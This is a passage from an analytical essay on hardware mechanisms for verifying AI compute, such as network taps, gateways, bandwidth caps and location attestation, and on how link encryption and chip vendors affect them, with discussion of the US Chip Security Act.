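All of this assumes the interlock gets the data before anything else encrypts it. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, when NVIDIA had published no details of encrypted NVLink. If a GPU's own ports encrypt, an interlock outside the chip receives ciphertext. The chip maker could put the interlock inside the chip, ahead of the encryption circuits, or give an external interlock the keys. Otherwise the operator would have to turn off the ports' encryption and rely on the interlock to encrypt the data.

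NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks a replacement network card from accessing GPU memory. TDISP could restore that access, but the customer's virtual machine would have to accept the card, so the control would depend on the consent of the customer whose work it checks.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link so that someone can check it later. On optical fibre the tap can be passive, with a splitter that diverts perhaps 5–10% of the light into a second fibre. This adds no delay, but it weakens the signal, so the link needs some margin. An active tap receives the data and sends it on, which adds delay but also lets the tap alter packets or their timing.

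Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a system that lets a verifier check traffic without receiving the data. The tap computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that in practice no other message shares, and sends it to the verifier with a timestamp and a signature. The operator stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure cluster. The cluster checks whether the data agrees with what the operator declared and reports the result without revealing the contents.

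| Where the taps sit | What passes there | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Users' requests, the model's answers, administrators' commands | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Training data, model weights | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Intermediate results of training and inference | 0.2–1.5% |

Taps at the edge are cheap because little data passes there. Cankaya starts from a cluster of 256 GPUs that generates about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes in the usual format for streaming answers, so the cluster sends out 0.77 Gb/s. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gb/s. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 as a safety margin and prices equipment for 60 Tb/s: 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. By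 comparison, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion. The $885,000 covers only parts, not the cameras, guards or inspections needed to ensure that every cable has a tap.

Inside the building, the optical links that join one cluster of 256 GPUs to others can carry about 205 Tb/s, more than 260,000 times the traffic that the cluster sends to users. That is too much data to store for later checks. Cankaya's design therefore puts a splitter on every link and uses an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to a single FPGA. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per cluster, or 0.2% of its price. The cost rises deeper in the cluster, because the operator may have to replace transceivers that don't work with splitters. The operator would also have to label each transfer with its job, layer and training step so that the verifier could match a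 sample to a declared task.

For storage links, one appendix gives 0.6–0.75%, but the parts it lists total $35,000–60,000 per cluster, which supports the lower range in the table.

### Copper links and hashing speed

Many links within a rack are copper, and passive splitters don't work on copper. A tap on a copper link has to receive the signal and resend it, as retimers already do, so Cankaya suggests copying the signal inside a retimer. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, and retimers for faster links will probably add more.

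A transfer between two GPUs through a switch crosses two links, so taps on both would add about 120 nanoseconds. A small write between two B200 GPUs takes 3.7 microseconds, so the taps would add about 3%, and delay alone needn't rule them out. The larger problem is that standard retimers have no output for the copied data, and their makers would have to add one. Copying traffic inside the switch chip instead would add no delay but would require the chip maker's cooperation. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

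Hashing at these speeds is also hard. Cankaya calculates that reading headers and hashing at 400 Gb/s would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests in which a server with a 32-core processor kept up with a nearly full 400 Gb/s link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, with every hash function tested except BLAKE3. None of the functions kept up with the smallest packets, which such a link can carry at 595 million a second.

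NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card was too slow when Amodo used its encryption engine to compute fingerprints. Throughput levelled off at about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. NVIDIA advertises 400 Gb/s for traffic that the card authenticates as it passes through, but in that mode the card reports only whether each authentication tag was valid, and software can't read the tag. So a card can compute a fingerprint of every packet at full speed without being able to give the verifier a record of them.

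The fingerprints must also be long enough that different packets rarely share one. On a 400 Gb/s link full of small packets, the first match between two different packets would come after about nine seconds on average with 64-bit fingerprints, and after over 1,000 years with 128-bit ones.

Amodo's working version needs something like a 2U server on every link. That is acceptable at the edge of a building but would be a lot of equipment for the thousands of links inside. The company plans to test FPGAs next.

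Stock exchanges already use similar taps. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, the German exchange, which has deployed dozens of FPGA devices to record and timestamp trading traffic. This is good evidence that the equipment is fast and reliable, but weaker evidence that such taps could read accelerator traffic, because an exchange receives the orders it records and doesn't need anyone else's keys to read them.

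### Taps on encrypted links

A tap between two encrypting ports records ciphertext. It can still hash the ciphertext, which fixes the bits the operator must account for later. Cankaya notes that in ordinary encryption the server's owner usually holds the session keys and can store them. After the session ends, the operator can give the keys to the secure cluster, which then decrypts the data.

For AES-GCM, this works even if the operator hasn't kept the ciphertext. The same key, nonce and plaintext always produce the same ciphertext, so the operator can regenerate the recorded bits and the cluster can compare their hash with the tap's. Besides the files themselves, the operator would have to keep the nonces, the exact places where software cut the data into packets, and any headers that the hash covers. Most systems discard these after delivery.

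Cankaya writes that most of the computing power behind frontier AI runs on unencrypted internal networks. This was probably true in April 2026, but that share will fall if operators turn on the encryption in newer NVIDIA systems.

An operator using a TEE can't hand over the keys, because the TEE is designed to hide them from the operator. If the keys disappear when the session ends, neither the operator nor the chip's manufacturer can recover them, so nobody can produce the data that the stored hash refers to.

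### A gateway that fingerprints everything in and out

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, turn the tap at the building's edge into a more detailed design, the Secure Gateway Device. All traffic between the accelerators and the outside world has to pass through it. A packet coming in takes the following path:

1. It arrives at the building encrypted, and the operator's own front-end equipment decrypts it.
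2. The gateway overwrites header fields that could hold arbitrary values, such as port numbers, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right connection.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries no information.
4. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fibre.
5. The packet continues to the servers.

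Outgoing packets take the same route in reverse.

Some of the header values in step 2 have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could interfere with connections. Neither the operator nor the verifier should choose these values alone, so each supplies a device that generates random numbers. Each device commits to its number before receiving the other's, and the gateway combines the two with XOR. The result is random as long as at least one of the numbers is.

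The two sides don't trust each other with the hashes either. The verifier supplies the hashing processor, and an optical splitter on its output gives the operator a copy of every hash. The operator already has the data, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator supplies equipment that evens out the timing of the hashes, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that this equipment hasn't changed them. Both sides have to trust the splitters, which they can inspect, but neither has to trust the other's chips.

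The verifier doesn't need to check every record. If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one false record in a thousand and 3,200 checks, the chance is 96%. The number of checks needed depends on p and the confidence the verifier wants, not on the size of the data centre.

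The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small group of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. Nobody has built the whole device yet. A Python simulation ran at only about 39 Mb/s, although other researchers have done similar header rewriting at 100 Gb/s on network switches. Holding packets for 10 milliseconds, the example in the paper, requires 125 MB of buffer for each 100 Gb/s link. That delay matters little to chatbot users but would be far too long for GPUs that exchange data every few microseconds, which is a good reason to keep the gateway at the edge.

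The gateway sits after the point of decryption because encrypted traffic would be harder to check. In separate work on taps, Cankaya expects traffic at the edge of the building to be readable in many cases, because providers often remove TLS at sites closer to their users. Cankaya and colleagues instead assume that operators encrypt traffic between their own sites, which seems the safer assumption. Google's PSP encrypts traffic all the way to the network card in the server, so there may be no cable carrying plaintext for the gateway to check.

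In that case the gateway hashes ciphertext and cleans up only the headers it can read. The operator stores the session keys along with the data, and once the keys are no longer in use, the secure cluster decrypts the records it selects. The paper suggests that the operator and verifier could generate the keys jointly, as they do with the header values. None of these steps helps when a TEE holds the keys.

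### Limits on bandwidth between servers

A bandwidth limit can restrict training without anyone reading the messages, because training a large model on many servers takes far more communication than running one. During training, copies of the model must repeatedly combine their gradients, which are the corrections each copy calculates for the model's parameters. Copies that answer users' requests don't need to communicate with one another.

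*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.34 TB, so a server that sends and receives one set every 10 seconds during training handles roughly 270 GB/s. For inference, 72 GPUs that each generate 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token produce only 1.4 MB/s. Training therefore needs almost 200,000 times as much bandwidth in this example, and it would still need far more than inference if the estimate were wrong by a large factor.

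They then tested the idea on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training two language models | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Answering text questions | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

They set the limit at 1 MB/s, with a second alert for more than 2 GB in an hour. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work independently and combine results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still reached 150–200 MB/s and set off the alert.

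Loading a model for legitimate use also exceeds the limit. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 GB, which would take about 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or having the verifier approve the weights on a separate server before they enter the cluster.

The experiment is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show what limit a real data centre would need. The text model ran on a single server, so it barely needed the link. For the largest models, which companies spread over many servers, the limit would have to go around the whole group of servers. The monitoring also ran as ordinary software on the operator's own machines, so a verifier would need more secure equipment before relying on the readings.

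Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company developing such a system, proposes capping traffic into and out of a rack of 72 GPUs at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. The company estimates the rack's maximum text input at about 1.8 MB/s and triples it to allow for formatting and encryption. Requests full of images could reach 30–60 MB/s, which is less than half the cap.

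Per GPU, Lucid's cap is about 1.7 MB/s and the cap in the experiment is 0.5 MB/s, so the two groups' caps are closer than they look. Cankaya's estimate of traffic at the building's edge is about 0.4 MB/s per GPU, which is below both caps but only slightly below the lower one.

Lucid estimates that its rules would make training a model ten times the size of today's largest at least 350 times less efficient. An AI research tool produced that analysis, and nobody had built or tested the system when the company published it. Besides the cap, the rules require a router to assign requests to racks at random. The racks could run only inference, with web searches and other tools running elsewhere. Lucid calls this last condition the most burdensome for AI developers.

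Specialised hardware could enforce a bandwidth cap more reliably than monitoring software. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype using DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each server tray, the unit that holds a few accelerators in a rack. Counting bytes takes much less processing than hashing them, so a card too slow for a 400 Gb/s hashing tap could still serve as a limiter.

Encryption barely affects a cap on traffic volume. The headers and tags it adds are easy to allow for, as long as the agreement states whether the cap counts them. If the endpoints send dummy packets to hide their activity, the measured volume is only an upper limit on the real traffic. The cap works the same way no matter who holds the keys, even if they are kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

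It also provides the least information. It can't show which model is running or what users are doing with it, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how well it would classify reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference with a small amount of training.

### Who holds the keys

| Who holds the keys | Bandwidth limit | Tap or gateway | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The operator** | Volume and timing | Hashes of ciphertext now, and the contents later if the operator kept the keys | Ciphertext, unless the operator shares the keys or the data reaches the interlock before encryption |
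| **A TEE** | Volume and timing | Hashes of ciphertext that the operator can't decrypt | Ciphertext, unless the interlock is inside the protected chip or the TEE admits it |
| **The control itself** | Volume and timing | The contents at once, but only if an active tap decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again | The contents at once, with the power to stop them |

Network operators have already faced the situation in the operator's row. Some put firewalls and intrusion detectors on the cable between two switches, and these devices could no longer read the frames once the switches began to encrypt with MACsec. The operator could move the inspection inside the switch, give the inspection device its own MACsec ports, or use MACsec's authentication-only mode. On an accelerator link, authentication-only mode would still protect the data from tampering, but a tap or anyone with access to the cable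 could read everything.

TLS 1.3 caused a longer dispute. Banks and other large companies used to record encrypted traffic inside their own networks to investigate fraud and faults. In older versions of TLS, a client could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's public key. A company that gave its monitoring equipment a copy of the server's private key could decrypt every such connection, including old recordings. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed this method. Both ends now create new keys for each connection, and the server's long-term key only proves its identity, so a thief who steals it can't read past traffic.

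In 2016 a banking industry group objected that its members would lose their monitoring, but the engineers who maintain TLS kept the change. ETSI, a European standards body, later published a variant in which the server reuses a key that the monitoring equipment also holds. Other companies could copy session keys from their servers to the monitoring equipment, or decrypt traffic at a device in the middle. Taps have similar options today, since they can either use stored keys or actively join the connection as an endpoint. The banks had their options because they owned the servers and wanted the monitoring to work.

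An operator that rents out accelerators with TEEs, however, has no keys to copy. Cankaya considers several alternatives. The parties could agree to leave the tapped links unencrypted, but this gives up the hardware protection against the operator. An active tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but this is more complex, adds delay, and requires the endpoints to accept the tap as a legitimate party. Or the checking software could run inside the TEE and sign its findings, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip's maker. Cankaya thinks rival states might refuse to do this. A domestic regulator might find it acceptable.

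Cankaya also argues that taps could replace some of the protection that TEEs provide, because a record of everything leaving the building would expose an operator that sent customers' data elsewhere. The record would discourage theft, but the operator could still read the data inside the building, which many of these customers are paying to prevent.

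## What the history predicts for external controls

Link encryption moved into chips, separate boxes kept a small market among buyers who distrust equipment makers, and anyone between two encrypting ports now gets ciphertext. Each outcome suggests a different future for external devices on accelerator links.

### Three predictions

External controls may be a step toward controls built into the chips. Taps, gateways and replacement network cards would show that an accelerator can be checked from outside, and chip makers would then build the same function into accelerators and network cards, as they did with Ethernet encryption. A control also works better inside the chip, where it can read data before a port encrypts it. Petrie and Aarne expect integration to give flexHEG its best security, because attackers would find it much harder to alter signals that never leave the chip. If the guarantee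 processor, which checks whether the accelerator follows agreed rules, is on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, nobody can divert accelerators from the supply chain before the processor is added.

External controls may last wherever the verifier does not trust the chip vendor. Governments still put their own encryptors on either side of networks whose equipment they distrust, and a state that wants to check a rival's accelerators has the same reason to choose its own device. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA, an American company, to explain whether its H20 processors had backdoor access, which NVIDIA denied. A government that suspects backdoors is unlikely to accept a certificate from an NVIDIA chip as proof that American companies are keeping a treaty. Washington would presumably have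 the same doubts about a certificate from a Chinese chip.

In the worst case, encryption at the endpoints could make most external controls useless unless the vendor gives them a key. This could happen without anyone intending it, because customers want protection from whoever runs the data centre and vendors respond by encrypting more links with each generation. A tap on those links records ciphertext. An operator that holds the keys could save them for the verifier, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides them from the operator too. Only devices that count bytes would work as before.

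Each prediction could hold for some controls but not others, depending on how closely the control resembles encryption. The resemblance is weak in several ways.

### The buyer may not want the control

Companies paid for encryption because they wanted to protect their own traffic, and moving it into the chip gave them that protection for less money. A control can leave its buyer worse off. An operator under a cap on training would be paying for a control that limits its own work, so it has no reason to ask NVIDIA to build that control into its chips. The demand has to come from a law, a treaty or the operator's customers.

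Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support. For xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which cost about $9.3 billion, that range runs from around $90 million to nearly $1.9 billion. If the guess is close to right, what can be installed depends more on politics than on the price of the hardware.

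Some controls do benefit the operator. Aarne argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that operators would gain from being able to prove how their data centres run. Customers would trust operators more, laboratories could continuously show that they meet security requirements, and deployment abroad could be safer. Much of the technology already exists. A GPU can prove that it is genuine and that its firmware is current, and confidential computing can prove which code is running.

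This argument holds for those proofs because a customer renting a GPU and a regulator inspecting one both want them. Few customers would pay to know that their supplier has trained no model above an agreed size. So vendors will probably build proofs of identity, software and location into their chips, but they probably won't build in limits on computing unless a government requires it.

### Standards need two willing ends

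When two MACsec ports have different keys, the link stops working and both owners want it fixed. But an external control involves an operator and a verifier, and the operator may prefer that it fail without the verifier noticing.

A standard for external controls therefore has to settle more than a frame format. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a problem that encryption engineers never had to negotiate. If the operator's data doesn't match a recorded hash, the cause may be cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but it will do little to deter cheating if the operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for its typical false alarms and agree in advance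 on how an investigation escalates.

Aarne considers missing standards and unfinished research the two main obstacles. Governments can't mandate a technology, or sign an agreement about it, without a precise specification. The history of link encryption suggests that a specification won't be enough, since MACsec took between 2 and 20 years to reach different kinds of chip. Google deployed PSP and NVIDIA encrypted NVLink without waiting for a common standard, because each controlled both ends of the link. A vendor could do the same with a control that runs from its own chips to its own servers, but then the vendor, rather than the verifier, would decide what the control reports.

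### A few firms decide what goes into accelerators

Buyers of Ethernet encryption could choose among makers of chips, network equipment and separate encryption boxes. When Cisco wouldn't repair CloudSec, its customers could buy something else. Far fewer firms make the accelerators that frontier AI developers use.

This could make absorption much faster than it was for encryption. A government with authority over one or two companies could get a control into most new accelerators without persuading a whole industry. The control might not need a new chip design. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop an accelerator unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its permission to run.

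It also lets a vendor block nearly everything. An accelerator with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so no outsider can add that feature alone. But Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components on an accelerator board, and one of the others might cooperate if the main designer refused.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the opportunity for hardware controls is temporary. Such controls are practical partly because so few companies can manufacture advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken in roughly the time needed to develop the controls.

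### A distrustful outsider has to be able to check it

Anyone can test most of what a MACsec port does by connecting it to a port from another maker. If the second port decrypts the frames, the first one follows the standard, though this test would not reveal badly chosen keys. No comparable test exists for an external control. The verifier has to know that the device recorded everything, and the operator has to know that it does nothing else.

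Building the control deep into the accelerator makes this worse. Petrie and Aarne concede that deep integration would make the design harder to move to other accelerators and make outside audits difficult. They suggest putting the guarantee processor in its own blocks of the chip and publishing the design of those blocks, so that the rest of the accelerator can stay secret.

Cankaya doubts that any published design solves the problem, because the verifier also needs proof that the manufactured chip matches the design. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would almost certainly miss it. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust,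 and never succeeded with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can compel the vendor to open its records and punish it for lying. Moving external controls into the accelerator chip is therefore plausible within one country, but much less so between rival countries.

### Taps that need no trusted chip

Cankaya therefore recommends that the field largely give up on processors that two hostile states can both trust. Each side would bring its own processor, as in the gateway design, where the operator recomputes the verifier's hashes. When the two sides later examine a sample of the operator's data, each also runs the check on its own machine, and a result leaves the room only if both machines produce it.

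Both sides still have to trust the splitters and one-way links that direct the light. These parts contain no logic (the simplest splitters are two strands of glass fused together), so inspectors can examine them under a microscope or remove one at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

The scheme can work without making cheating impossible, as long as a state that wants to stay undetected would expect to lose by cheating. Suppose that state would gain 10 from a secret training run and lose 200 if exposed. Any chance of detection above 5% makes the run a loss on average. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, and need not be tamperproof.

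But this reasoning fails against a state that is ready to break the agreement openly. Petrie and Aarne distinguish verifying past work from making a credible promise about future work. For the first, it is enough that tampering leaves traces. The second needs more, such as an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone opens it. A tap can provide assurance about past work but not about future work, because an operator who unplugs it still has working accelerators.

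The scheme also relies on access to buildings instead of trust in chips. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters, what they touch, how the taps are cabled and what radio signals the servers emit, as well as random inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Neither approach would be much use to states that refuse to admit inspectors.

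The two papers disagree about how much a verifier has to learn. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits are especially promising, and give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only enough outside bandwidth to carry text. Cankaya thinks aggregate measures such as total bandwidth can't catch covert development, and wants evidence that identifies each pass of data through a model.

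Much of this disagreement is about which rule the controls would enforce. External controls can still count the bytes in encrypted traffic, and that count can support a cap on large training runs but not a list of approved models or forbidden uses. Endpoint encryption therefore most weakens agreements that regulate what the models do.

### Who could hand over a key

Vendors don't normally have the keys to their customers' links, because the chips generate new ones for each session. To let an external control read the traffic, a vendor would have to redesign the port to pass the control either the session key or a readable copy of the data.

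NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer published in August 2025, opposes built-in controls that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. It compares them to the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while the government kept access to the keys. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and the government's access undermined confidence in it. NVIDIA argues more broadly that any such mechanism is a single point of failure that attackers will look for.

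That is a serious argument against a master key or a secret shutdown command. It is weaker against a port that gives a device the operator has agreed to a key for that operator's links only. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls. But a control that the operator could switch off at will would be of little use to a verifier, so the two sides would have to define consent as agreement at the start, with no right to withdraw without the verifier noticing.

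FlexHEG meets part of NVIDIA's objection, since its design would be open and agreed parties would have to approve updates. The version that permanently disables an accelerator after tampering is much closer to what NVIDIA rejects.

The operator could also avoid relying on the vendor by leaving link encryption off or storing the keys itself. A company that trains its own models on its own servers may lose little by doing this, but a cloud company would lose a lot, because its customers pay to keep it from seeing their data.

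### How long integration would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate how soon accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware could replace those without it at the frontier of AI development. They add two periods:

1–4 years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs

\+ 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones

= 3.7–7.9 years

The first period is a rough guess. The second comes from the research group Epoch AI, which examined how quickly each generation of NVIDIA chips stops being useful for frontier work. The second period would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because new chips would take longer to outweigh the old ones.

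The timeline starts when the manufacturer begins active work. If one began in December 2026, the older chips would stop mattering at the frontier between the middle of 2030 and the end of 2034. Integrated hardware can no longer be deployed at large scale by 2027, as FlexHEG's designers wanted because companies plan to build so many data centres between 2025 and 2030.

Ansari cites another estimate, that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to deploy widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. The upper ends of the two ranges are close, but the estimates aren't independent because Onni Aarne worked on both.

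Retrofits avoid most of the wait because an operator can add them to accelerators it already owns, and they depend less on the accelerator's designer. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card or the chip that manages the server's hardware, or using a spare PCIe slot. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. Cankaya wants taps that operators can install in weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the hardware the taps monitor.

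Cankaya's figures are requirements, though, and no one has shown that a complete system can meet them. Scher and Thiergart's two years have also passed. They estimated the work involved and did not predict that anyone would pay for it, but a short development time doesn't help until someone starts the work.

An attacker can separate a retrofitted device from the accelerator more easily than a built-in one, so the retrofitted device needs a secure enclosure and guarded delivery.

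Even if NVIDIA began integrating a control tomorrow, these estimates suggest that the external stage would last nearly four years, and possibly eight, because operators would need external devices to cover chips without the integrated control. If AI companies are as close to automating AI research as many of their employees believe, that period could include the decisions the controls are meant to inform.

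### What is ready in 2026

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a working system or prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a prototype, and the rest are speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

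The mechanisms for monitoring computing show the pattern:

| Mechanism | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Doesn't cover companies that run their own data centres |
| Software that recognises training from power use, network traffic and chip activity | Deployable with a cooperative operator, otherwise near-term | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise |
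| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can split its work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection, otherwise near-term | Can't by itself tell AI training from a climate simulation |
| Meters on the chip that count operations | Requires R&D | No functional prototypes |

Recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it.

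The chip has enough room for the meters. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track operations and traffic on NVLink and PCIe. Engineers could adapt these for governance at the lowest cost, but they built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where operators cooperate, and an enclosed guarantee processor where more assurance is needed.

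Ansari considers the paper's main finding to be that the mechanisms treaty verification depends on most are rated the least mature. These are meters in the chip, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware. The mechanisms that work today suit a government supervising companies that mostly cooperate.

Encryption hardly affects the controls in the first four rows, because none of them requires reading the data on a link. Endpoint encryption therefore threatens fewer controls than the most pessimistic version of the prediction implies, though these include the taps and interlocks that could reveal the most.

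### NVIDIA's own location checks

While others were proposing devices to attach to NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA was building its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data centre GPUs, mainly so that they can spot overheating, faults and idle machines. A small program on each server, called an agent, collects these readings but can't change the server's settings. The agent also checks that each GPU is genuine, using attestation, a technique from confidential computing. It sends the GPU's measurements, signed with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA, to an NVIDIA service. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

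On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

This is a large change for NVIDIA, which resisted lawmakers' proposals to put tracking devices on its GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the company said it doesn't install "secret tracking devices". The software is consistent with NVIDIA's stated principle in one respect, since the customer knows about it, but it is harder to describe as optional.

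The requirement is still limited. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed penalties or an enforcement procedure. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about six weeks' output of Vera Rubin racks at the rate NVIDIA reports. The check on whether a GPU is genuine works only on Blackwell and Rubin chips, not the older Hopper chips.

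According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool judges location from server readings and communication delay. Delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives 0.8 milliseconds after the server's request, the signal has travelled at most about 160 km there and back, and the chip is within 80 km (50 miles) of the server. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would need the chip's private key, so that another device could answer for it. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main security problem.

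Voltgrid News reports a location accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, which is what export control requires, but a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

Fleet Intelligence is the best evidence so far that vendors absorb controls, but it doesn't fit the idea that controls go through a separate-box stage, because no separate tracking box came first. NVIDIA added a government's requirement to a product its customers already used, much as encryption for PCIe went straight into software and ports.

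It also shows why distrust could keep outside devices in use. Anyone can read the agent's source code, but NVIDIA's keys sign the evidence and NVIDIA's service evaluates it. An American agency may accept that arrangement, but a Chinese agency has no way to check it.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill in this area would also leave accelerator links unchanged. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, first planned a stronger version. Reuters reported that it would have directed regulators to prevent chips from starting without a proper export licence.

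The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, dropped that idea. Under the bill, companies that make advanced AI chips would have to keep track of where the chips are, and tell the government when they suspect that a prohibited user has obtained some (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) allows three methods: facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip itself.

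The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The group says a software update could add location checks based on signal timing without changing the hardware. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data on their use, until after a feasibility study.

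Chip companies resisted even this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment. Its announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

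The bill has advanced quickly since then. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the bill received the last lawmaker's approval it needed to be included in the final version. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

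If it does, it will push vendors towards tracking in their own software. Some of the bill's supporters don't trust NVIDIA much either. Eastland describes senators questioning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company complied with export controls, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing him of lying about what he knew of chips reaching China. Of the three methods the bill permits, inspections at the customer's site depend least on trusting NVIDIA.

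### What the laboratories have asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to pace everyone together don't exist. FlexHEG's designers set out to solve a similar problem, but the statement doesn't name a tap, a chip or any other device.

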